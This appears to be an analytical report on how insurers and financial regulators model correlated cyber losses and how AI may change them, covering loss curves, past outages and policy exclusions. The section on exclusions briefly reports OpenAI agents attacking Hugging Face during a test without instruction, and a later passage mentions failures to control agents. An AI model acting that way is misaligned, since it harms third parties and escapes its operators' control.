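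Murray and colleagues combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from each expert's stated range. The total therefore reflects the experts' uncertainty, but the method cannot correct a mistake they all share. The AI of October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are also dated, because the study's hypothetical future AI could solve every task in both benchmarks, and Cybench is already saturated.

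The models are more useful for showing which missing facts matter most. Cyber ranges with active defenders could replace some guesses about success rates, and better incident records could do the same for the number of attempts. Benchmarks for deception would also help, since neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests it. To show which side gains, researchers would also need to estimate how much AI helps defenders.

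An annual average also leaves out timing. If 1,000 businesses each lose $1 million once in a decade, the annual average is the same whether the losses are spread across the ten years or all happen in one week, but having them all in one week could bankrupt the businesses' insurer.

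## How insurers model losses from shared failures

Insurers use catastrophe models to estimate the cost of accumulation, which is when many insured losses have one cause. These models simulate rare, large events to estimate how much an insurer could lose and how often.

### Why cyber losses arrive together

A property insurer can reduce its risk by selling policies in many places, because a fire in one city does not make a fire in another more likely. This helps a cyber insurer much less, because customers in Lisbon and Chicago may use the same cloud provider, operating system, security software and payment service. Amazon and Microsoft control about half of the cloud market, according to Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD Outages*.

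According to figures from the risk-analytics firm CyberCube, cited in Insurance Times (2025), yearly cyber premiums total more than $16 billion, and the combined limits of all policies, the most that insurers could have to pay, total just under $3 trillion. Claims worth about 0.5% of those limits would use up a year's premiums.

Shared dependence can cause losses to accumulate in several ways. One is malware that spreads from company to company, as NotPetya did in 2017. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) models this spread as an epidemic in which companies become infected and later recover. In its simulated portfolio, the chance of losing more than €1 million in a single day rose from negligible at the start to 60% on day 24.

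Attackers can also exploit one product wherever they find it, without having to spread from one victim to another. In 2023 criminals did this with MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and stole data from many of the organisations that used it. The number of possible victims depends on how many organisations run the product and how quickly they patch it.

An accident at a shared supplier tends to cost less than an attack, because nobody has to pay a ransom, restore destroyed data or notify people whose records were stolen. AI that writes exploits faster mainly affects attacks, while hurried patching, a suspected cause of the November 2026 outages, would cause more accidents.

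### A portfolio of 10,000 policies

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 identical policies, each with a 2% chance per year of a $100,000 loss, and the losses are independent of one another. The insurer should expect 200 losses a year, costing $20 million. The 1-in-200 loss, the annual total that has a 0.5% chance of being reached or exceeded, is only about $24 million.

The model can also include a shared event, such as a long failure at a cloud provider that 30% of the customers use. If the event has a 1% chance of happening each year and costs each affected customer $100,000 on top of any ordinary loss, the average yearly cost rises by just $3 million, but the 1-in-200 loss rises to about $320 million. The table shows how these figures change when the event changes.

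| Shared event | Average yearly loss | 1-in-75 loss | 1-in-200 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20m | $23m | $24m |
| 1% chance, hits 30% of policies | $23m | $24m | $320m |
| 2% chance, hits 30% | $26m | $320m | $320m |
| 1% chance, hits 50% | $25m | $24m | $520m |
| 0.4% chance, hits 30% | $21m | $23m | $24m |
| Two unconnected events, each with a 1% chance and hitting 15% | $23m | $170m | $170m |

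Doubling the event's frequency barely changes the 1-in-200 loss, because the event already occurred more often than once in 200 years, but it raises the 1-in-75 loss from about $24 million to $320 million. Widening the footprint, the share of policies that the event hits, raises the 1-in-200 loss to about $520 million. If AI made shared failures more frequent, insurers would therefore see losses rise at a different point on the curve than if AI made each failure hit more policies.

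In the row with a 0.4% chance, the event would still cost $300 million, but it is too rare to affect the 1-in-200 loss, the level that the European Union's Solvency II rules use for insurers' capital. An insurer that looked only at the 1-in-200 loss would miss the event.

Selling more policies does not protect an insurer against a shared failure. With 100,000 policies and no shared event, the 1-in-200 loss would be about 6% above the average instead of 18%, but a cloud failure would still hit 30% of the customers. Spreading customers across two providers helps more, as the last row shows, although moderately bad years then become more frequent.

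Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, look for the best mix of cloud providers in an invented portfolio of 5,000 small and medium-sized firms. They assume that premiums are proportional to expected losses, so customers of an unreliable provider pay more. In most of their results, the least reliable provider gets the largest share of the portfolio. The insurer can therefore profit from that provider's customers in ordinary years but be badly exposed if the provider fails completely.

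### From a list of events to a loss curve

To build a real catastrophe model, the modeller first lists many possible events of different sizes. A 2019 study by CyberCube and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, which helps insurers buy insurance of their own, used 23 scenarios, according to Insurance Journal (2019). The scenarios included a long outage at a major cloud provider and widespread data loss from a leading operating system.

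Modelers then assign each event a yearly frequency. This is the weakest step, because there have been few large cyber events and the technology has changed since most of them. Lopez and Nkameni consider the probability of such a catastrophe impossible to evaluate accurately, and calculate only what it would cost if it happened.

The modeller next works out the event's footprint by identifying which customers depend on the failed product, directly or through a supplier. Not all of them will suffer equally, and modellers rely partly on experts to judge how well organisations would cope. CyberCube built the results of a survey of experts, run with the reinsurer Munich Re, into its model, according to an announcement on Business Wire.

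Duration and daily cost determine how much each affected firm loses. In Lopez and Nkameni's model, a firm loses a fixed amount per day until the service returns or a backup plan starts. The backup plan reduces the daily loss, which falls steadily to zero after the service returns. For example, an online bookshop that loses $10,000 a day in a three-day outage and needs two more days to recover would lose $30,000 during the outage and $10,000 during the recovery. If a backup plan starts after two days and cuts the daily loss to $4,000, the total falls from $40,000 to $28,000.

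Policy terms determine how much of the bookshop's loss the insurer pays. Most policies have a waiting period, a number of hours at the start of an interruption for which the insurer does not pay. Many also have a sub-limit, a lower maximum payment for particular kinds of claim. With a 12-hour waiting period and a $25,000 sub-limit, the insurer would subtract $5,000 from the $40,000 loss and then pay $25,000 of the remaining $35,000. If the shop had been back to normal within ten hours, the insurer would have paid nothing. CyberCube found that the strictest terms for widespread events could cut the 1-in-100 loss for US cyber insurers by 55% to 65%, according to the trade publication Insurance Insider US.

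Finally, a computer simulates many years, drawing events at random according to their frequencies and adding up the insurer's losses in each year. If it simulates 100,000 years and ranks them by total loss, the 500th largest total is the 1-in-200 loss. Plotting all the totals against their return periods gives the loss curve. Simulating more years makes the curve smoother but doesn't show whether the frequencies are right.

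### What NotPetya and MOVEit cost

Modellers compare their results with past events, but nobody knows exactly what those events cost. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) collected 93 public estimates for 24 large cyber events since 1998. Ten of the events had only one estimate or several identical ones. Many figures came from popular lists of the "worst viruses", which may have been copied from one another.

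NotPetya is the costliest event since 2010 in that collection. The White House estimated the total economic loss at $10 billion, which became the standard figure, although another study gave a range of $3 billion to $57 billion. Insured losses had passed $3 billion by 2019, according to Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*.

About 85% of the insured loss from NotPetya fell on property policies that insurers had not written with cyberattacks in mind. Two claims made up more than 80% of the insured loss, and all the others totaled roughly $600 million. NotPetya is therefore good evidence that malware can do billions of dollars of damage across many countries, but much weaker evidence of what happens when thousands of cyber policies pay out together. WannaCry, which had spread a month earlier, caused about $4 billion in total losses, of which insurers paid only $50–60 million.

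Published estimates put the economic loss from MOVEit at $9.9 billion to $15.8 billion by multiplying the number of stolen records by a standard $165 each. Johansmeyer noticed that this method would give one fairly small reinsurer a loss of $198 million, nearly 80% of its yearly premiums. Insurers told Johansmeyer that their combined loss was about $700 million and that the total was below $1 billion. Those conversations were informal, but the per-record method deserves little trust because it produces such an implausible loss for a single victim.

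### The CrowdStrike outage

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 disrupted hospitals, banks, shops and airlines, which cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights. Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against outages, estimated that the update directly cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. The modelling firm Cyence put the economic loss at $1 billion to $3 billion, with a best estimate of $1.7 billion.

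Estimates of the insured loss were closer together. CyberCube gave $400 million to $1.5 billion, and Guy Carpenter's *A Closer Look* (2024) gave $300 million to $1 billion. Parametrix expected $540 million to $1.08 billion, assuming insurance covered 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses (Artemis, *Parametrix estimates CrowdStrike insured losses at between $540m and $1.08bn*). The insurer Coalition put the loss for US policyholders at no more than $960 million (Day, 2024, *Coalition puts CrowdStrike industry loss at $960mn or under*).

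The share of the damage that was insured depends heavily on which estimate of the economic loss is right. Parametrix's range for insured losses would be 32% to 64% of Cyence's $1.7 billion estimate. Johansmeyer chose the $1.7 billion partly because $5.4 billion seemed too high compared with the insured losses, so using the $1.7 billion to calculate the insured share would be partly circular.

Several things limited the insured loss from the CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike released a fix within about an hour, so many companies recovered before their waiting periods ended. Guy Carpenter puts the typical waiting period at 4 to 12 hours. It also estimates that the outage affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance. Some policies did not cover accidental failures, or covered them only up to a low sub-limit. Many businesses also have no cyber insurance, including 57% of those in the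 UK, according to a 2025 government survey cited in Stewarts' *2025 sees sharp rise in cyber insurance claims*.

In CyberCube's model, a loss as large as the one from the CrowdStrike outage can be expected every two to six years. A 1-in-200 loss in the same model can reach 234% of yearly premiums, or about $35 billion, which is more than 20 times the top of CyberCube's range for CrowdStrike. The outage tested the models' assumptions about footprints and waiting periods, but it was too small to test their estimates of extreme losses. Guy Carpenter estimates that a ransomware attack on a widely used operating system could cost insurers $600 million to $2 billion, about twice its estimate for CrowdStrike.

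### Amazon's bad morning

On 20 October 2025 two of Amazon's automated systems tried to update the same data at once, and much of its largest cloud region stopped working. CyberCube estimated that the outage affected nearly 70,000 organisations, more than 2,000 of them large. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimates that US companies lost $500 million to $650 million.

CyberCube estimated the insured loss at $38 million to $581 million and thought the low end was more likely. It expected Amazon to compensate customers and some companies to decide that filing a claim was not worth the effort.

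The range is so wide partly because the outage lasted about as long as many waiting periods. Parametrix divides it into a severe phase of 2 hours 36 minutes, which fell at night in the United States, and a patchier one of 7.5 hours. *AWS outage could represent a moderate cyber re/insurance event* (Jain, 2025) reports an earlier CyberCube count of 15 to 16 hours of disruption. Under a policy with a typical waiting period of 8 to 12 hours, a customer affected only by the severe phase would receive nothing, while one with problems for 15 hours might have a valid claim. This gap in coverage is real, although Parametrix benefits from drawing attention to it because it sells policies that pay for short outages.

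Nine days later a faulty configuration change disrupted Microsoft's cloud. Guy Carpenter calls such mid-sized events "Kitty Cats" (small catastrophes) and counted five between May 2023 and the CrowdStrike outage. It estimated that five in one contract year could together cost insurers more than 10% of their premiums, so an insurer that prepares only for a single enormous event could still take substantial losses from several smaller ones.

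### Why the models disagree

In 2023 Guy Carpenter compared three companies' models using its own database of 1.8 million policies. The models' estimates ranged from $5 billion to $25 billion for the 1-in-50 loss and from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion for the 1-in-200 loss, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber loss models still render a scatterplot, variance runs high*. For 2024 the 1-in-200 estimates ranged from $20 billion to $46 billion, or 120% to 277% of premiums (Insurance Business' *Cyber insurance market expands as global risk dynamics shift*).

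The models agreed better about the rarer loss, but this does not prove that modellers understand rare losses better, especially as no modeller has ever observed one. In the portfolio of 10,000 policies, two modellers who put the yearly chance of the cloud failure at 1% and 2% would agree almost exactly on the 1-in-200 loss, but their 1-in-75 losses would differ thirteenfold.

The companies also made different assumptions about the events themselves. CyberCube's ransomware scenario hit more policyholders than the others' did, and its data-theft scenario included large fraud losses. All three companies disagreed about how much a cloud outage would cost each firm (ProgramBusiness' *Cyber Models Put 1:200-Year Loss Event at Up to $33.4B*). Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024), a later comparison, found that policyholders' revenue was the main source of disagreement, particularly for extreme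 losses. Policyholders' industry and country mattered less for extreme losses, because a large enough event affects every kind of firm.

### Predicting large events from small ones

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) uses past insurance claims instead of scenarios. The researchers used a language model to search claims from 2020 to 2024 for losses with a common cause, and found more than 150 events with at least two victims. The number of victims per event was consistent with a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in size made events rarer by the same factor, about 5.5.

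They extrapolate from the data to estimate that an event 100 times the size of MOVEit would happen about once every 206 years. They assume it would cost about $200 billion, which is no more than the world has lost in a single natural disaster.

The 206-year figure is an average of results that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 621 years. The calculation also uses the number of victims as a stand-in for financial losses, although CrowdStrike cost more than MOVEit and had fewer victims in the weighted count. Two other statistical distributions, in which very large events are even rarer, fitted the data slightly better, but not by a meaningful margin.

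A $200 billion economic loss is also hard to convert into an insured loss. If insurers covered 10% to 20% of it, as Parametrix assumed for CrowdStrike, they would pay $20 billion to $40 billion, close to the commercial models' 1-in-200 range. If they covered 70%, as the figures for MOVEit suggest, they would pay $140 billion. The claims also end in 2024, before AI systems could turn patches into working exploits within hours, so the estimate cannot reflect any effect of that ability on how often attackers hit many organisations at once.

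## Insurers' and regulators' AI scenarios

Past claims are a poor guide to attacks that use the AI of 2026, so insurers and financial regulators have turned to scenarios. A scenario estimates what an imagined event would cost, without predicting that it will happen. The headline figure does not reflect how likely the event is. A $1 trillion event has an average annual cost of $1 billion if its yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, and $10 billion if its yearly chance is 1 in 100.

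### A $3.5 trillion attack on payments

A widely quoted scenario from Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, predates the current AI models. It estimates that an attack on a major payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. Half of that would fall on the United States ($1.1 trillion), China ($470 billion) and Japan ($200 billion). The trigger is an unprecedented, highly sophisticated attack on several financial firms at once, according to CIR Magazine's *Lloyd's tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack*. Lloyd's expects recovery times to vary with the structure and resilience of each economy.

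The $3.5 trillion is a shortfall against the growth economists would otherwise expect, so much of it would never become an insurance claim. Cyber premiums were only about $9.2 billion in 2022, and Lloyd's said insurance would cover a small portion of the loss (Carrier Management, 2023). The loss exceeds the combined limits of all cyber policies worldwide in 2025. Lloyd's also states that the scenario does not replace the disaster exercises it requires of insurers in its market.

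AI could make such an attack more likely, because a sophisticated attack on several firms at once used to need a large, skilled team. It is less clear that AI would keep the payments system down for longer.

### Many AI scenarios, few numbers

Insurers have since published many scenarios that involve AI. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, written for CyberCube by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, sorts them into six families. Three cover legal trouble over how a model was built, wrong answers that people act on, and bad decisions that an AI system carries out itself. The other three cover physical accidents, attackers' use of AI, and failures in the supply chain behind AI services. The last two are closest to ordinary cyber insurance.

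The CyberCube paper gives no loss, frequency or recovery time for any of the six. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* describes another six AI-driven incidents, also without loss figures. The insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM named four scenarios in September 2026: payment fraud using faked video or audio, a data breach, a faulty AI output that harms a third party, and an outage at a critical AI provider. According to Hinton's *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (2026), they did not say which policy would pay for each.

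Insurers have loss figures for events without AI. In an older Moody's model, for example, the 1-in-200 loss from a US attack with data-destroying malware is more than $14 billion. To adapt that figure for AI, a modeller would have to decide how much more often such an attack would happen and how many more companies it would reach.

CyberCube came closest to putting a figure on AI risk in April, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) estimates how far an insurer's loss ratio, the share of premiums spent on claims, could rise above plan within a year. The company's model put the chance of a 10-point rise at 25%, a 20-point rise at 10% and a 30-point rise in the "low single-digits".

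The US industry had a 30-point rise in 2019, which CyberCube links to a serious Windows flaw and to criminals who began renting out ransomware. That does not prove the model wrong, because an event with a 3% yearly chance has about a 26% chance of happening at least once in ten years. But the model's results do not measure the effect of Mythos Preview, because they used existing settings that CyberCube said it now had reason to review.

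These scenarios also describe a bad year rather than a catastrophe. Swiss Re projects worldwide cyber insurance premiums of $16.4 billion for 2026, so a 30-point rise in the ratio of losses to premiums would cost insurers about $4.9 billion. Commercial models' estimates of a 1-in-200-year loss for 2024 started at $20 billion.

### What AI changes in a model

Insurers disagree about how AI will change the frequency and severity of cyberattacks. In *Cyber insurance* (2026), published before Mythos Preview, Munich Re expects AI agents to affect the frequency of attacks more than their severity, at least in the near term. Analysts from Guy Carpenter expect both to increase, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*. Guy Carpenter (2026) also expects better defences to offset some of the harm and calls the overall effect uncertain.

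The difference matters for an insurer's capital because capital rules use the 1-in-200 loss. More frequent shared failures could make expensive years much more common while barely changing that loss, as in the earlier portfolio of 10,000 policies.

All of these expectations are expert judgements, and the claims data so far are mixed. Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026) finds that claims from medium-sized and large businesses in Europe and the UK were the least frequent in five years, though the average claim was growing. The number of claims from small businesses rose sharply, and those claims were also larger. AI helping unskilled attackers against weak targets could explain this pattern, but so could criminals moving to easier victims for other reasons. Swiss Re reports that AI-related claims remain limited.

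Losses can also grow quickly without AI. The Casualty Actuarial Society cites figures showing that insured cyber losses rose from $500 million in 2019 to $4–6 billion in 2025, and attributes a sharp price correction during that period to ransomware. It suggests that actuaries revisit their assumptions about frequency, especially for suppliers that many customers share.

The speed of exploitation is the best measured. Laux and colleagues write that the time to exploit a flaw is falling from months to hours, and the laboratory tests on Firefox and Windows patches support this for some flaws. But assuming that attackers exploit every flaw within hours would exaggerate the danger, because VulnCheck's figures show that they start using many flaws only months after publication.

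Evidence on the number of capable attackers comes from individual cases. In early 2026, one attacker used AI tools to compromise more than 600 FortiGate security devices in at least 55 countries. According to Laux and colleagues, this attacker was unsophisticated and relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages rather than flaws in the devices. The case shows that AI can widen the reach of someone with modest skills, but modellers can't estimate from one case how many such people there are.

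Laux and colleagues expect AI coding tools to increase the footprint by making the same code libraries ubiquitous, so that one flaw would affect more companies. This is plausible, but they do not measure it. Recovery has received the least attention of these inputs. An insurer could reasonably test a longer recovery time for an attack that hits thousands of firms at once, because they would all need the same specialists at the same time.

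### When an AI provider fails

Companies that rely on the same AI model can all lose it at once. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) cites a McKinsey figure that 88% of organisations use AI regularly. Guy Carpenter (2024) warned that a compromised model could become a single point of failure for everyone who depends on it.

Guy Carpenter's analysts later told the actuaries' meeting that AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that usually concerns catastrophe modellers. Both views can be right, because many people may use a service without depending on it. If an AI chatbot goes down for an afternoon, a law firm's staff may just work more slowly, while an online shop whose agent handles every order may stop selling.

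Insurers find it hard to tell from outside how much a customer depends on an AI provider. Laux and colleagues point out that a scan can show that a company uses Claude but not what for, and that a questionnaire soon goes out of date. Suppose 60% of the customers in the 10,000-policy portfolio use the same AI provider, and each one that depends on it would lose $100,000 in a long outage. The insurer faces $60 million in losses if a tenth of those users depend on the provider, and $300 million, as much as in the cloud failure, if half do.

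An outage is also only one way for a provider to fail:

- A provider may withdraw a model. In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 was available for three days before the US government forced its withdrawal, and it returned on 1 July with new safeguards. Few customers could have come to depend on it in three days. The same order against a model that companies had used for a year could interrupt thousands of businesses, and a policy might not treat a government order as an insured cause.
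- A model may keep running but give bad results after an attack or a faulty update. Nobody may notice for weeks, and the losses could fall on professional liability policies instead of cyber policies.
- A flaw in a connector, the software that links a model to a company's files and tools, may expose every company that installed it.

Adding AI provider outages to a catastrophe model could count some losses twice, because AI services run on the same large clouds as other software and a cloud failure may take down an AI provider too. A modeller who treated cloud and AI outages as unrelated would also underestimate how bad the worst year could be. But a customer that has prepared a second AI provider may be able to switch within hours, before the policy's waiting period ends. Insurers could ask about backup providers when they set a price.

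### Cheaper cover as attacks improved

Cyber insurance has been getting cheaper, although rising risk should eventually raise prices. Swiss Re puts the fall in rates at about 13% in 2025 and 5% in 2026, which together reduce the premium for the same cover by about 17%. If claims stayed the same, a loss ratio of 50% would rise to about 60% without any effect from AI. That increase is as large as the first jump in CyberCube's model.

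*Cyber Insurance Prices Stabilize (for the Most Part)* (Howard, 2026) reports that US cyber insurance rates stabilised in the third quarter of 2026 after 13 quarters of decline. The rating agency S&P still considers Europe "particularly vulnerable" because prices there keep dropping. It expects worldwide premiums to grow by 0% to 5% in 2027 and 5% to 10% in 2028, and thinks US rates might rise in the second half of 2027. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* warns that further price falls could cause a period of losses across the cyber insurance business.

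These prices are weak evidence that insurers think AI is harmless, because Swiss Re reports more supply of cover than demand, and an insurer that raises its price alone may lose the customer. The recent US change is equally weak evidence that insurers fear AI, since Swiss Re attributes it to pressure on profits.

Many customers have too little cover for a severe attack. Swiss Re estimates that large companies buy cover with average limits of about $120 million in the United States and $90 million in Europe. In its claims database, an average of ten losses a year over the past five years would have exceeded $120 million. Swiss Re suggests that some companies may need to double their limits, though it profits when insurers sell more cover. Higher limits would protect individual companies but increase what insurers owe after a failure that hits many of them at once. S&P expects reinsurers to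 absorb most of that accumulated risk.

Only 10% to 20% of small and medium-sized businesses have cyber insurance, and among the very smallest the share is 5% to 10%. An attack that spread mainly among these businesses could cause great economic harm while costing insurers relatively little.

### What policies exclude

Most insurers appear not to have said whether they cover losses caused by AI. Romanosky and Robinson of RAND inferred this from the absence of wording in insurers' regulatory filings, which they read for a September 2026 report, though they found some insurers that exclude AI losses (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). When a policy doesn't mention AI, neither the customer nor the insurer can be sure what it covers. NotPetya caused a similar surprise when most of its insured losses fell on property policies. *Cyber premiums are falling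 as AI attacks accelerate* (Insurance Business) reports that Moody's considers such hidden exposure harder to price when AI speeds up attacks.

Cyber policies offer more certainty, but not complete certainty. Swiss Re thinks that typical ones may already cover some AI incidents, because an AI model can count as a computer system. But policies often distinguish malicious attacks from accidents, and Laux and colleagues argue that AI blurs that line. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test without anyone ordering them to. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that insurers are now adapting their definitions of a hack to cases like this. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re reports that some insurers have introduced separate AI policies or added AI clauses to existing ones (Insurance Business, *Gallagher Re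 identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*).

Older exclusions also limit what insurers can lose, but they leave customers without cover for some of the largest events. Since 2023 Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies in its market to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. To use that exclusion, an insurer has to show who was responsible, and AI can make that harder. Many policies also exclude failures of electricity, telecommunications and the internet's main links.

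The third restriction penalises slow patching. The insurer Chubb, for example, has offered terms that give customers 45 days to fix a published flaw and then make them bear a growing share of any loss. A 45-day allowance made more sense when attackers usually needed weeks to write an exploit. Shortening it to a few days would encourage faster patching, but it would also penalise a hospital that was testing a patch carefully. Hurried patches can also cause insured outages.

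### Can anyone insure the worst losses?

Munich Re's chief underwriter for cyber, Jürgen Reinhart, says most cyber risks are uninsured "even though they are insurable", and the company thinks some of the discussion about AI agents is hype. Worst-case scenarios do little to weaken the company's confidence, since an insurer can limit each policy, raise its prices every year and refuse customers with poor security.

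*The AI Boom* (2026), an opinion article published in Insurance Journal in May, argues that insurers can model losses only if the losses are uncertain, limited in size and fairly rare, and that AI models such as Mythos are eroding those conditions. The Geneva Association (2023), a research body funded by insurers, had concluded from the Lloyd's scenario that extreme cyber risk was too big for insurers and reinsurers to tackle alone.

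This disagreement arises partly because people are considering different losses. More frequent ordinary attacks would make cover expensive, but insurers could still sell it. A failure that hits many policyholders at once is harder to insure, because higher premiums help only if insurers collect them before it happens. A policy normally lasts 12 months, and AISI's February estimate implied that the length of security tasks AI could complete would grow nearly sixfold in that time. A premium that was sensible when the policy began may therefore no longer match the risk by the time it ends.

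Policy limits cap what insurers can lose, so Munich Re may be right that the business can survive. The doubters have a stronger case about society's losses, because someone still has to pay for anything above the limits or within an exclusion. Gallagher Re takes a position between the two. It recommends that reinsurers limit their total exposure to AI risks and treat them as perils that affect the whole market, according to The Royal Gazette.

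Insurers can pass some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors lend money and earn interest, but if a specified disaster occurs, they lose some or all of the money they lent, and the insurer uses it to pay claims. The insurer Beazley arranged the first cyber catastrophe bond in 2023, for $45 million. The market has grown since, but it remains small compared with estimated 1-in-200-year losses of tens of billions of dollars. Investors also want to know how likely they are to lose their money, and AI has made that harder to estimate.

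Under a government backstop, taxpayers would pay losses above an agreed level. The United States has shared terrorism losses with insurers in this way since 2002, and its Treasury asked for views on a cyber version in 2022. A backstop could encourage insurers to offer higher limits and cover more kinds of event. It could also give them less reason to demand good security from customers, unless insurers had to pay a substantial share of losses first. The Lloyd's scenario strengthens the case for planning a backstop, but it can't establish the level of losses at which taxpayers should start paying.

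### What financial authorities have said

Central banks worry more about whether people can still make payments and banks can still lend than about insurers' profits. In April 2026, finance ministers, central bankers and regulators urgently discussed Mythos Preview during the International Monetary Fund's meetings in Washington, according to Healy, McCoy and Hopkins (2026).

The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* says recent progress in AI represents a "significant increase" in the risk to financial stability from cyber and operational weaknesses. Attacks could become more sophisticated and do more damage, and firms could disrupt their own services by patching faster and more often. The second risk would remain even if defenders always patched flaws before attackers could exploit them. The report's summary does not estimate the probability or cost of either.

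The Bank wants firms and authorities to check whether they could recover from a deep cyberattack, and whether key technology suppliers are resilient enough. It plans to consult on new rules for managing cyber risk, and wants to implement the UK's regime for critical third parties, which lets regulators oversee suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The regime addresses accumulation more directly than rules for individual banks do, because a bank can't repair a cloud or AI provider that it shares with its competitors. According to UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, the main message is that AI could change the speed, scale and economics of an existing risk.

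At the end of August, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 countries that risks from frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). The Financial Stability Board, which Bailey chairs and which coordinates financial regulators internationally, also issued its own warning to the G20 (Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*).

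The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) shows increased concern, citing more sophisticated agents, better open-weight models and recent failures to control agents. It describes cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat than in July, partly because more financial firms now rely on the same technologies and providers. It also reports that the UK financial system has been resilient so far.

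A paper on cyber insurance from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, says it "remains to be seen" whether the new AI models will make cyber resilience better or worse overall.

Regulators have tested recovery from cyberattacks more than they have tested AI scenarios. In 2024 the European Central Bank asked 109 banks how they would recover from an attack that damaged the databases of their core systems. The exercise assumed the break-in had succeeded, so its lessons still apply if AI makes break-ins easier. It could not show how much more often break-ins would happen, or whether many banks could recover at the same time from the failure of a shared supplier.

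Lloyd's has rehearsed a smaller shared failure, a four-week scenario in which a cyberattack stopped a broker from answering requests about claims and policies (Lloyd's, 2026). Participants depended heavily on central guidance and on services shared across the market. An event that produces claims may therefore also leave an insurer unable to pay them.
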